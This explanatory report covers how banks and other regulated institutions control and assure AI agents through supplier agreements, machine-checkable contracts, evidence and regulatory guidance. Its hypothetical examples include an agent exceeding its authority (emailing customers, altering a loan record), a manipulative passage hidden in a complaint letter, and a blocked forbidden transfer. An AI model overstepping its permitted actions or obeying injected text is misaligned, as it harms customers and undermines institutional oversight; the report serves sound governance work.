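# How regulated institutions assure AI agents through contracts and evidence

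## AI agents, regulated institutions and two kinds of contract

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carries them out with software tools, so it can change things as well as answer questions. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies now give agents access to records, payments and customers. These regulated institutions must answer to a regulator for how they work, whether a clerk, a computer program or an outside company does the work. An institution can build limits on an agent into software and write them into its agreements with suppliers. It then needs evidence that the limits hold. Finance has the most agent-specific guidance so far.

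### One task from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to a bank to complain that it charged a £30 late-payment fee twice, and the bank passes the letter to an agent. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot open an account record or pay anyone. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the letter, the bank's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The instructions might tell the agent to investigate fee complaints, refund up to £100 and leave all contact with the customer to staff.

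The model first outputs a request to search the bank's fee policy. The harness runs the search and adds the relevant passages to the model's next input. This step, called retrieval, lets an agent work from the bank's current documents. The harness may also supply memory, which consists of notes saved from earlier work, such as a record that the bank reversed another fee for this customer in March. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. Here, the call names the refund tool and gives the account number and the amount, £30. The harness executes the call with a credential that the bank issued, and the payment system returns a result. If the refund is confirmed, the model drafts a letter for a member of staff to send, but if there is an error, it may try something else.

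*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes agentic AI in much the same way, as a system that works towards a goal by splitting it into sub-tasks, calling tools, observing the results and revising its approach. Some definitions also require independence. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, reserves the term for systems that plan, reason and execute tasks "with limited human oversight", as Reuters (2026) puts it. An agent that waits for a person at every step hardly meets that definition. The broader definition fits regulated work better, because a closely supervised agent still holds credentials and can misuse them.

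Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) point out in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the tool calls it issues. Earlier mistakes still matter, since retrieving an out-of-date fee policy leads to a wrong refund two steps later. The bank's instructions are only text, and a model can produce a call that contradicts them, either through its own error or because someone has hidden a manipulative passage in the complaint letter. A £100 ceiling that exists only in the instructions therefore depends on the model following it.

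Estimates of how many institutions use agents depend on what counts as use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. That figure includes 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had reached the later stages, which the researchers label scaling and transforming. Fintechs reported more adoption (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and the researchers warn that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% as "already experimenting" with agentic AI, which is probably the safer reading. A later UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial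 Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found higher adoption. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms in the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and that only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even with planned deployments included, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In Hong Kong, 13% of financial institutions have agentic AI in place and another 56% plan to adopt it, according to Zhou (2026) in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*. An agent that pays refunds on its own would go beyond what most of these institutions do.

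### Who answers for a supplier's agent

Few institutions build all of this themselves. A supplier may provide the model, a finished agent, or a service in which agents do work that the institution cannot see. In the UK survey, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they assessed as highly material.

The institution is still responsible, partly for legal reasons. The regulator authorises the bank and its rules bind the bank, while the company that sold the agent often holds no such licence. If buying a service transferred responsibility, a bank could escape its obligations by outsourcing, and a customer with a wrong refund would have to pursue a company she had never dealt with. The Legal 500 reports that, under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's consumer-law guidance, using a third-party supplier does not transfer responsibility for what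 an agent does. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, also said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would use its existing regime for senior managers to hold bosses personally responsible for wrongdoing.

There is also a practical reason. The supplier decides what its product can do, but the bank decides which records the product can reach, which credentials it holds and which customers it affects. The supplier may know nothing about those choices. This division of decisions is common, as 63% of the firms in the Cambridge survey run internal workflows on somebody else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt).

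Not all firms and suppliers accept this allocation. Among the regulators that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed, 38% placed primary responsibility for AI on the regulated institution, their most common answer. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. Both groups most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case, and more than a fifth of each favoured shared accountability, compared with 9% of regulators. These opinions do not change anyone's legal position, but they suggest that some institutions expect their suppliers to take on more responsibility than a regulator will allow.

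### Two meanings of "contract"

Lawyers and engineers both write contracts for agents, and they mean different things by the word.

A supplier agreement is a contract between the institution and a supplier that gives each of them rights against the other, which a court or arbitrator can enforce. A technical contract, which nobody signs, is a precise statement of what an agent may and must do, in a form that software can test or enforce. The idea comes from engineering, where a component's contract states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return.

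A ban on contact with customers illustrates the difference. The agent may draft a letter, but a person must send it. This limit is sensible given how hard each action is to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by that measure, and treats a draft for a person as fully reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse.

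In the supplier agreement, the limit becomes the supplier's promise that its agent will send nothing to the bank's customers. The supplier also promises to report any breach promptly and to bear a stated part of the cost. Suppose the supplier then updates the agent, and over a weekend the agent emails 4,000 customers about refunds that the bank has not agreed to. The bank can demand an explanation, claim money and perhaps end the agreement, but the customers have already received the emails. Some terms can take effect earlier. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights and control over model updates among the points that firms now negotiate, and a bank that received notice of the update could have tested it first. These terms work only if people use them in time.

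In the technical contract, the same limit becomes a test on tool calls. Xiao and colleagues build each contract from three parts: a set of conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false, an assumption about the agent's environment, and a guarantee about the agent's own behaviour. Their example concerns refunds. The assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. With their vocabulary a bank could write the guarantee for customer contact as

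G ( Call(send_message) → Subset(recipient, staff) )

where the outer G means "at every step". In words: whenever the agent calls the tool that sends messages, every recipient must be on the staff list. Xiao and colleagues translate such formulas into small checking programs that contain no AI model, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict. The checker examines each proposed call before the harness executes it. An email to a customer fails the test, the checker blocks the call, and the customer receives nothing. If the bank adds an assumption that the staff list is available and the list goes missing, the checker blocks the call on that ground and distinguishes this failure from a breach by the agent. The same checker can also run later over recorded sessions.

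A technical contract can block a prohibited action in advance, but it can often detect a missed obligation only afterwards. If the bank also requires the agent to pass every unresolved complaint to staff before it finishes, the checker has no step to block, because a later step could still satisfy the rule. It can record a failure only when the session ends.

The checker also covers only what is visible at the interface between the agent and its tools. The bank's case-management system may automatically send the customer a letter whenever someone closes a complaint. If the agent closes the complaint, the checker registers only a permitted call, but the customer still gets the letter. Several agents together can have a similar effect. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so that the group performs an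 action that none of them could perform alone. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers and uses the supplier's own email service, its calls may never reach the bank's checker.

The supplier agreement can cover that last gap, because a promise binds the supplier wherever its agent runs. The agreement can also bind the supplier's staff and subcontractors, who might write to customers without using an agent, and set who pays to put things right. It cannot correct the bank's own mistakes. If an employee puts a customer's address on the staff list, the agent can email the customer even though the supplier has kept its promise and the checker has applied its rule correctly.

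### Assurance, evidence and deployment

Somebody therefore has to check whether a limit holds in the running system. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that an agent stays within stated limits. The evidence for "no customer contact" might be a manager's signed statement, a policy document, an export of the permissions attached to the agent's credential, or the record of a test in which staff tried to make the agent email a customer and failed. Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. Hsu and colleagues propose marking every important claim about an agent by its origin: measurement, a check against the live configuration, a signed document, a named owner's word, or nothing. Their scheme also exposes contradictions, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the credential permits writing. A supplier's statement about its product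 can serve as evidence, but by itself it does not show how the bank has set the product up.

Evidence has to be about a particular deployment, meaning one agent as installed, with its model version, instructions, tools, credentials, data sources, memory, owner and environment. The same product can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. Hsu and colleagues contrast an agent that has read-only credentials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with the same product given credentials for live systems. They also count the time at which the configuration was in force as part of the deployment, because a new model version or an extra tool can change what the agent does even if nobody decides to give it more authority.

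A good benchmark score does not amount to assurance. A benchmark gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scores the results, usually with tools and data that the benchmark's designers chose. An agent that settles 95 complaints out of 100 correctly scores well, but if it emailed a customer while settling one of them, it also broke its limit, and the average does not show that. The institution needs a floor, a pass-or-fail condition that no good result elsewhere can offset. Hsu and colleagues accept a product's benchmark result as one input to a claim about a deployment, but never as a substitute for it. They say shared benchmarks would let institutions compare agents and might help banks that cannot afford to run their own evaluations, though defining what such a benchmark should test needs more technical work.

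Other certificates attest that an organisation manages AI well. The best-known standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, under which accredited outside auditors examine who is responsible for AI, which risks the organisation reviews and how it keeps records. Hsu and colleagues rate it the closest existing regime to certification, though they note that it doesn't cover the behaviour of any particular agent. Although they have an interest in the point, because their working draft promotes a new instrument to fill this gap, it follows from what the auditors examine. A certified bank probably has someone whose job includes reviewing the staff list, but the bank still has to check in the deployment itself whether that person has removed the customer's address.

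## What regulators ask of institutions that use AI agents

If a bank's AI agent emails customers it should not have contacted, the bank has to explain itself to its regulator. What the regulator can demand depends on the kind of document it relies on. A statute or regulation binds the bank, and breaking it can lead to a fine or an order. Guidance describes practices the regulator considers sound, and a bank can usually achieve the same result in another way. Regulators also write tools to help their examiners, who inspect banks, decide what to look at. Nearly everything regulators have written specifically about agents is guidance or an examiner's tool. The binding duties are mostly older and more general, and they apply to an agent because they apply to the work it does.

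### The American guidance that leaves agents out

Banks have long used mathematical models to score loan applicants and estimate losses, and a faulty model can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on this risk in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and, at the Federal Reserve, SR 26-2.

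In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the three agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude generative and agentic AI, because both are novel and changing quickly, as well as deterministic software that only follows rules. The refund agent and the checking program that blocks its emails are therefore out of scope. If the agent calls a credit-scoring model, the guidance probably still covers that model but not the agent.

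The guidance has little legal force, even for the models it covers. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They planned to ask banks and others for information about AI, including agents, "in the near future".

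Regulators' guidance on model risk left a gap on agentic AI, and a contributor argued in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers would now have to sort out the problems themselves. The article cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave large gaps. Because generative AI was barely in commercial use in 2021, the percentage gives little idea of how many banks face such claims.

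### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed the excluded systems on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a supervisory framework specific to AI, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The name misleads outsiders because the OCC (2026), following an executive order of that autumn, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, including an ordinary refund agent.

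The main principle is that a bank's "control intensity could increase with the potential consequences" of an agent's failure or misuse. The OCC classifies risk by those consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed over to the agent, and how closely people oversee it, more than by the agent's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

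The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls (in the loop and on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
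| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Human controls (in the loop and on the loop); governance and accountability; reporting and transparency; performance monitoring |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and repair failures while essential work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

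Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. A human in the loop approves an action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches an agent work independently and can step in. The OCC places supplier risk under assurance, so examiners will judge a supplier relationship partly on whether the bank can show that the controls in the supplier's product still work.

The purpose component comes closest to the technical contracts described earlier. Mayer Brown reports that a bank may write an agent's boundaries in testable terms and separate the actions the agent takes alone from those that need review or escalation. The OCC also suggests that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". For example, the refund agent might notice that a customer has also overpaid loan interest and correct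 the balance accurately. The customer is better off, but the agent has changed a loan record it was not authorised to touch, and its next such correction may be wrong.

The OCC gives examiners four illustrative risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as the lowest, for human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 as the most critical, for uses that combine significant autonomy with possible customer or financial harm. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2. An agent that drafts customer letters for staff would therefore move to a higher-risk tier if the bank let it send them.

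Two banks could classify the same agent differently and both have defensible reasons, because the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to a tier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors that examiners may weigh, including reversibility, autonomy, the scope of permissions, the sensitivity of data and whether anyone can trace an output to its reasons. For an agent that issues small refunds, some of these factors suggest lower risk and others higher. Each payment is small and the bank can probably correct it, but the agent moves money without human approval, and one fault could repeat across thousands of accounts before staff notice.

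Examiners may also look at whether ordinary controls suit AI agents. A bank traditionally validates a model before use and again at intervals. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a check at one point in time may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run, or when a supplier can change the underlying model. Conventional monitoring detects outages, but an agent can refund the wrong people while running normally. For such failures, the OCC suggests limits on the rate of actions, a way to stop the agent and a tested way to continue the work without it.

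### How a document without legal force still matters

The OCC says the framework creates no requirements, and Steptoe notes that banks need not even use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown describes its wording as mostly about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners must not treat AI as a separate category of risk or insist on a separate statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept. They are supposed to look for AI's effect on the risks that a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

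An OCC regulation sets a more general limit on how the agency uses supervisory guidance. In the copy published by CustomsMobile, the OCC commits that examiners will not formally criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance and that it will not bring enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct, and may criticise specific practices that could harm a bank's safety and soundness.

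Because of this distinction, an examiner writing about the agent that emailed 4,000 customers could not object that the bank had ignored the OCC's component on permitted use, but she could object that the bank gave the agent access to its customer email system with no means of stopping it, and that the emails misstated what customers would receive. The misstatements may also break consumer law. According to the Legal 500 article, the OCC holds that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, and it names false statements about fees, rates and account status as a particular danger. The framework would have helped the examiner find the problem, but her grounds for acting on it would come from existing law.

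The framework also covers only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, so a state-chartered bank under another supervisor falls outside it. Other parts of American supervision are still changing. The OCC's list of bulletins for 2026 includes a final rule in August on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal criticisms that examiners issue. In September the agency proposed guidance on third-party risk, and in November it extended the comment period. A bank negotiating with an agent supplier now cannot be sure what the final guidance will contain.

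### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board published its final practices in October 2026. They become legally binding on banks only if the Board's members, which are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, put them into their own rules.

The Board's practices include risk-based triggers for human approval, meaning that a firm decides beforehand which actions are risky enough to need it. For example, a bank might let an agent issue refunds of up to £100 alone but require approval for larger refunds and for any payment to a new account. The OCC also ties human involvement to the risk of the action rather than requiring it at every step.

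The Board compared agents to "synthetic employees" in its June draft but removed the comparison from the final text. The phrase could have misled firms about which controls work. A bank can train, discipline or dismiss an employee, and a court can hold her liable for her actions. None of these measures restrains an agent, so its limits have to come from its permissions and the people who set them.

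### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but "agent" is not a legal category in it. Its duties depend on what a system is for, and the main ones apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. An agent that decides loan applications would count as high-risk, but a refund agent normally would not.

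Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

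In the meantime, a bank that uses an agent to decide on loans is still subject to the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The bank is also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. DORA concerns failures of information technology and the suppliers behind it. A firm that buys a technology service remains fully responsible for meeting its own obligations. It must assess the supplier before signing, keep a register of its technology contracts, report major incidents and, for services that support critical or important functions, plan how it would leave. DORA also prescribes some contract terms. Its definition of technology services covers most agents that a supplier hosts, whether or not the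 AI Act counts them as high-risk.

DORA probably governs more of a European bank's AI agents today than the AI Act does. But DORA has little to do with whether an agent's decisions are right. An agent that never goes offline but wrongly rejects applicants may raise no issue under it.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, and its financial regulators apply existing rules to agents. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty covers a misleading email whether a clerk or an agent wrote it. The senior managers regime described earlier also applies when firms use agents.

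The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, also has expectations on model risk, in force since May 2024, for banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, whereas the American agencies limit theirs to quantitative estimates and exclude agents by name. It is therefore harder for a British bank to argue that a system that produces text falls outside its model controls. The expectations are not rules, but a supervisor will ask a bank that departs from them to explain why.

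In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers need, but it did not ask for a new statute on agents.

### Health care and public bodies

American health law is similarly general. The privacy and security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind hospitals, most other health providers and health insurers. The rules do not specifically address agents, but they impose fairly concrete duties on any system that handles patient records. A hospital must control who and what can reach electronic records, and log activity in the systems that hold them. For purposes other than treatment, it must generally limit use to the minimum necessary.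 A billing agent that needs only dates and procedure codes but can open every patient's full file is hard to reconcile with that limit. A supplier that handles patient data for the hospital must sign an agreement about it, and is directly liable for some breaches of the rules.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. It focused on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had to test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency had to stop using a system that did not meet these minimum practices unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum bound executive branch agencies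 but gave citizens no right to sue under it. If an agency's use of an AI agent to help decide benefit claims violated the memorandum, a claimant would have to rely on other law to challenge it.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

Supporters of general duties argue that a wrong refund does a customer the same harm whether a person or an AI agent made it, so a rule about refunds should not depend on the technology. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* calls the OCC's version of this technology-neutral supervision, in which examiners judge the risks of a particular use and do not restrict a tool merely for being new. A separate regime would also need a definition of "agent". A definition based on sophistication might miss a simple program that initiates payments, which the OCC regards as the greater danger, while a broad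 definition would cover drafting assistants that can do little harm. Technical rules also become outdated quickly. The OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to keep revising it, which is much easier with an examiner's tool than with a regulation.

Those who want specific rules reply that a general duty leaves banks unsure what is required. The American Banker article makes this complaint about the April guidance. The OCC's framework only partly answers it, because it lists considerations but doesn't specify how much control is enough. The OCC accepts that controls designed for older technology may be inadequate for agents. Softly worded guidance may also favour less careful banks, which can give agents broad permissions and save money until something goes wrong.

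Supply chains provide another argument for regulating AI developers directly. Greenberg Traurig describes a bank that buys ordinary software without knowing that it relies on another company's AI model. The bank has no contract with that company, yet it remains accountable for the result. A rule that applied directly to the model's developer would place a duty on the party able to fix the fault. This may not require a law about agents, because under DORA European authorities can already oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector, whatever those suppliers sell.

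Much of the disagreement is about whether the rules lack a duty or a standard of proof. The general duties already make the institution answerable, and a new rule that repeated this for agents would add little. They are much weaker on evidence. No regime described here specifies how many attempts to provoke a forbidden email a bank's agent must withstand before it goes live, or how often the bank must repeat the test. The case for agent-specific standards is strongest for evidence, and regulators could issue them as guidance, as the Treasury Committee asked, without creating a separate body of law. Until they do, each institution has to set its own threshold and be ready to defend it to an examiner.

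## Stating what an agent is allowed to do

A bank can defend its controls to an examiner only if it has written down what the agent is supposed to do, precisely enough that a test could show the agent failing to do it. Most agents start from a vaguer description. A payments manager might ask for an agent that "sorts out failed payments" without saying whether it may change an account number, write to the customer or send the money again.

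### From a purpose to a testable claim

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) breaks a request to an agent into four written parts: what it means, which evidence the agent may rely on, which method it must follow and what authority it has. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The part on meaning identifies the traveller, the trip and the latest acceptable arrival. For evidence, the agent must use the current booking, the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. The method requires the agent to check the policy before it searches and to release any held fare if a request for approval fails. The agent has authority only over domestic trips in the same cabin that cost at most $200 more. Within those limits, it may hold a fare and draft a notification, but it may not buy the ticket without approval.

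Armesto and Kolb ran no experiment to test their proposal, and both are executives of a company that develops agent software. They also accept that writing these parts down moves the ambiguity rather than removing it. Someone still has to decide whether $200 is the right limit, but other people can now see the figure and dispute it.

A test from network engineering helps find the ambiguity that remains. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that changes a computer network's configuration. If two changes pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths, the instruction is ambiguous, and the agent should ask a person instead of picking a reasonable default. Payment instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a customer has saved two payees called J. Patel, and the bank's only rule is that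 a corrected account number must belong to a saved payee. Both accounts pass, so the rule needs another condition.

### The boundary formula

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for the finished claim. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a short signed document about one deployment, which they drafted for MLCommons, a non-profit best known for AI benchmarks. One of them previously led the OCC as Acting Comptroller. For a deployment D, they write the operating boundary as

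S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does without a person. O is the operating domain, the setting in which the institution has decided the agent may work. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the control envelope, all the controls on it. The institution claims that the agent works reliably inside this boundary and makes no claim about what happens outside it.

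Each element must have a value that an observation could contradict. "The agent is safe" does not qualify, because people could argue indefinitely about whether a given event disproved it. The claim also does not cover fairness, data governance or consumer compliance, which Hsu and colleagues leave to other frameworks, so an agent could stay inside its boundary and still treat some customers unfairly.

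### Autonomy and operating domain

The tiers draw on the levels engineers use for automated driving. Each tier is defined by what the agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person | Drafts one client email on request |
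| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, while a person approves every material action | The person, at any time | Fills in a loan application and pauses before each write to a system |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and asks for help when uncertain | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates unusual ones |
| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |
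| U | Unknown, because the institution has not specified the limits, the fallback or the permitted actions | Undefined | Any agent without a stated boundary |

U stands for "unprofiled". It is a finding that the institution must fix, unless it suspends the agent or formally accepts a high risk.

A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention. The institution also can't determine an agent's tier through settings alone. If people approve everything by reflex, a T2 agent is operating at T3, and proving this takes evidence about the reviewers as well as the software.

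The operating domain covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance and expect the list to grow. They also require the agent to detect when it has left its domain and stop, refuse or pass the matter to a person. For instance, an agent that researches markets should refuse an instruction about margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral.

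### Actions and controls

The action classes run from reading a record to creating another agent.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, search policy | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
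| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
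| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, hand over credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

On this scale alone, an agent that reads records all day without supervision ranks as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Hsu and colleagues leave data theft out of scope, so the scale treats reading as having nothing to undo. This works poorly for hospitals, because nobody can reverse the disclosure of a patient's file. The profile partly compensates by recording, alongside the tier, how sensitive the data is and five other risk factors, such as the number of people affected.

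Bilal and colleagues divide tools more coarsely, into those that read, propose or execute. A bank would find this too coarse, because adding a case note and releasing a wire transfer both count as execution. But their scheme also ties each level of autonomy to the evidence the agent must collect, the independent checks its actions must pass, a plan for reversing them and a budget. They offer this as a template that nobody has yet validated at every level. Their survey of network and IT operations found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for those that change things.

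The last element, C, draws on a catalogue of 55 controls in six layers:

- **Model:** the agent plans before it acts, cites evidence and refuses work outside its scope.
- **Tool:** credentials carry the fewest possible permissions, caps limit transactions, and dangerous tools are simply absent.
- **Harness:** people approve actions, and the software logs every call, limits each session and includes a tested way to stop the agent.
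- **Environment:** the agent runs apart from live systems, with restricted network access and a way to roll back changes.
- **Inter-agent:** where several agents work together, rules limit what they may delegate and how far a failure can spread.
- **Control plane:** where many agents share a platform, the institution registers each agent and tool, records its versions and tests it before release.

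These layers are not equally strong. Withholding a tool is a stronger control than relying on a refusal in the model layer, because an agent cannot call a tool it does not have, even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Hsu and colleagues record which controls an institution has chosen and test whether they exist, but leave the choice to the institution and its regulators.

### A payment-exceptions agent

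Suppose about 400 payments a day fail at a British bank, often because a payee's account number is wrong or missing. Staff call these payment exceptions. For each one, the bank's agent reads the case, works out the likely fault, drafts a repair (a corrected payment instruction) and writes an internal note. A payments operator checks the repair and, if she approves it, releases the payment with her own credential. The agent may not move funds or contact customers. Hsu and colleagues sketch an agent much like this one, and the other details here are invented.

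| Element | What the bank writes | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| T | T2. The agent takes a case as far as a drafted repair. An operator approves each repair after seeing the payment, the old value and the new value. | Operators accept nearly every repair within seconds, including wrong ones that the bank planted. |
| O | Sterling payments within the UK of up to £10,000 by personal customers, which failed because of missing or wrong payee details. Payments that staff have stopped over fraud or sanctions are outside the domain. | The agent drafts a repair for a payment that the sanctions team is holding. |
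| A⁺ | A1, A2, A3 and, within A5, case notes only. | An export of the agent's permissions shows that it can also edit customers' addresses. |
| A⁻ | A4, A6 to A12 and every other write in A5. The ban covers moving funds and contacting customers. | A note that the agent writes causes another system to send the customer a letter. |
| C | Model: the agent cites a record for every value it changes. Tool: it has read-only access to payments and customer records, can write only to the notes field, and has no payment or messaging tool. Harness: the bank provides an approval screen, a log of every call, a limit on steps per case and a stop switch. Environment: the agent has no network route to the payment-release system or outside email. | The bank's documents describe a block on outside email, but a test message from the agent's server arrives. |

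The inter-agent and control-plane layers do not apply, because the bank runs a single agent that is not part of a shared platform.

Two of the limits are less obvious than the ban on moving funds. The agent may not close a case (A6), because closing one could trigger an automatic letter. It also may not route work (A4), and it does not need to, because when it cannot find a repair it writes a note and leaves the case in the operators' queue. T2 requires a person to approve every *material* action, so the agent fits this tier only because the bank has treated notes as immaterial. The bank should record that decision, which is reasonable only while nobody acts on a note as though it were an instruction.

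Some of these observations would prove the claim false before anyone came to harm. If the credential can edit addresses, the boundary is wrong from the first day, even if the agent never uses the permission. Blocked attempts are harder to classify. Hsu and colleagues give a worked example of an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, with a minimum requirement of no *attempted* customer contact. But when they describe the payments agent in live use, a control blocks and logs a forbidden transfer, and they do not say whether this counts against the claim. The bank should decide in advance how to treat such attempts. It could count any attempt during testing as a failure, and investigate any blocked attempt in live use.

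### What a good repair looks like

An agent could stay inside this boundary all day and draft 400 wrong repairs. Hsu and colleagues deal with quality of work through floors and test results, which sit beside S(D) in the full profile. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, instead puts acceptable results inside the contract. She adapts design by contract, a software method in which programmers specify what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Each of her behaviour contracts covers one consequential decision and has five parts:

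b = (C, I, A, V, G)

Some letters are the same as in S(D), but they have different meanings. For a decision to correct an account number, the bank might fill them in as follows:

- **C, context:** the caller's authority and the evidence required, here the original payment, the rejection code and a current entry in the bank's account directory.
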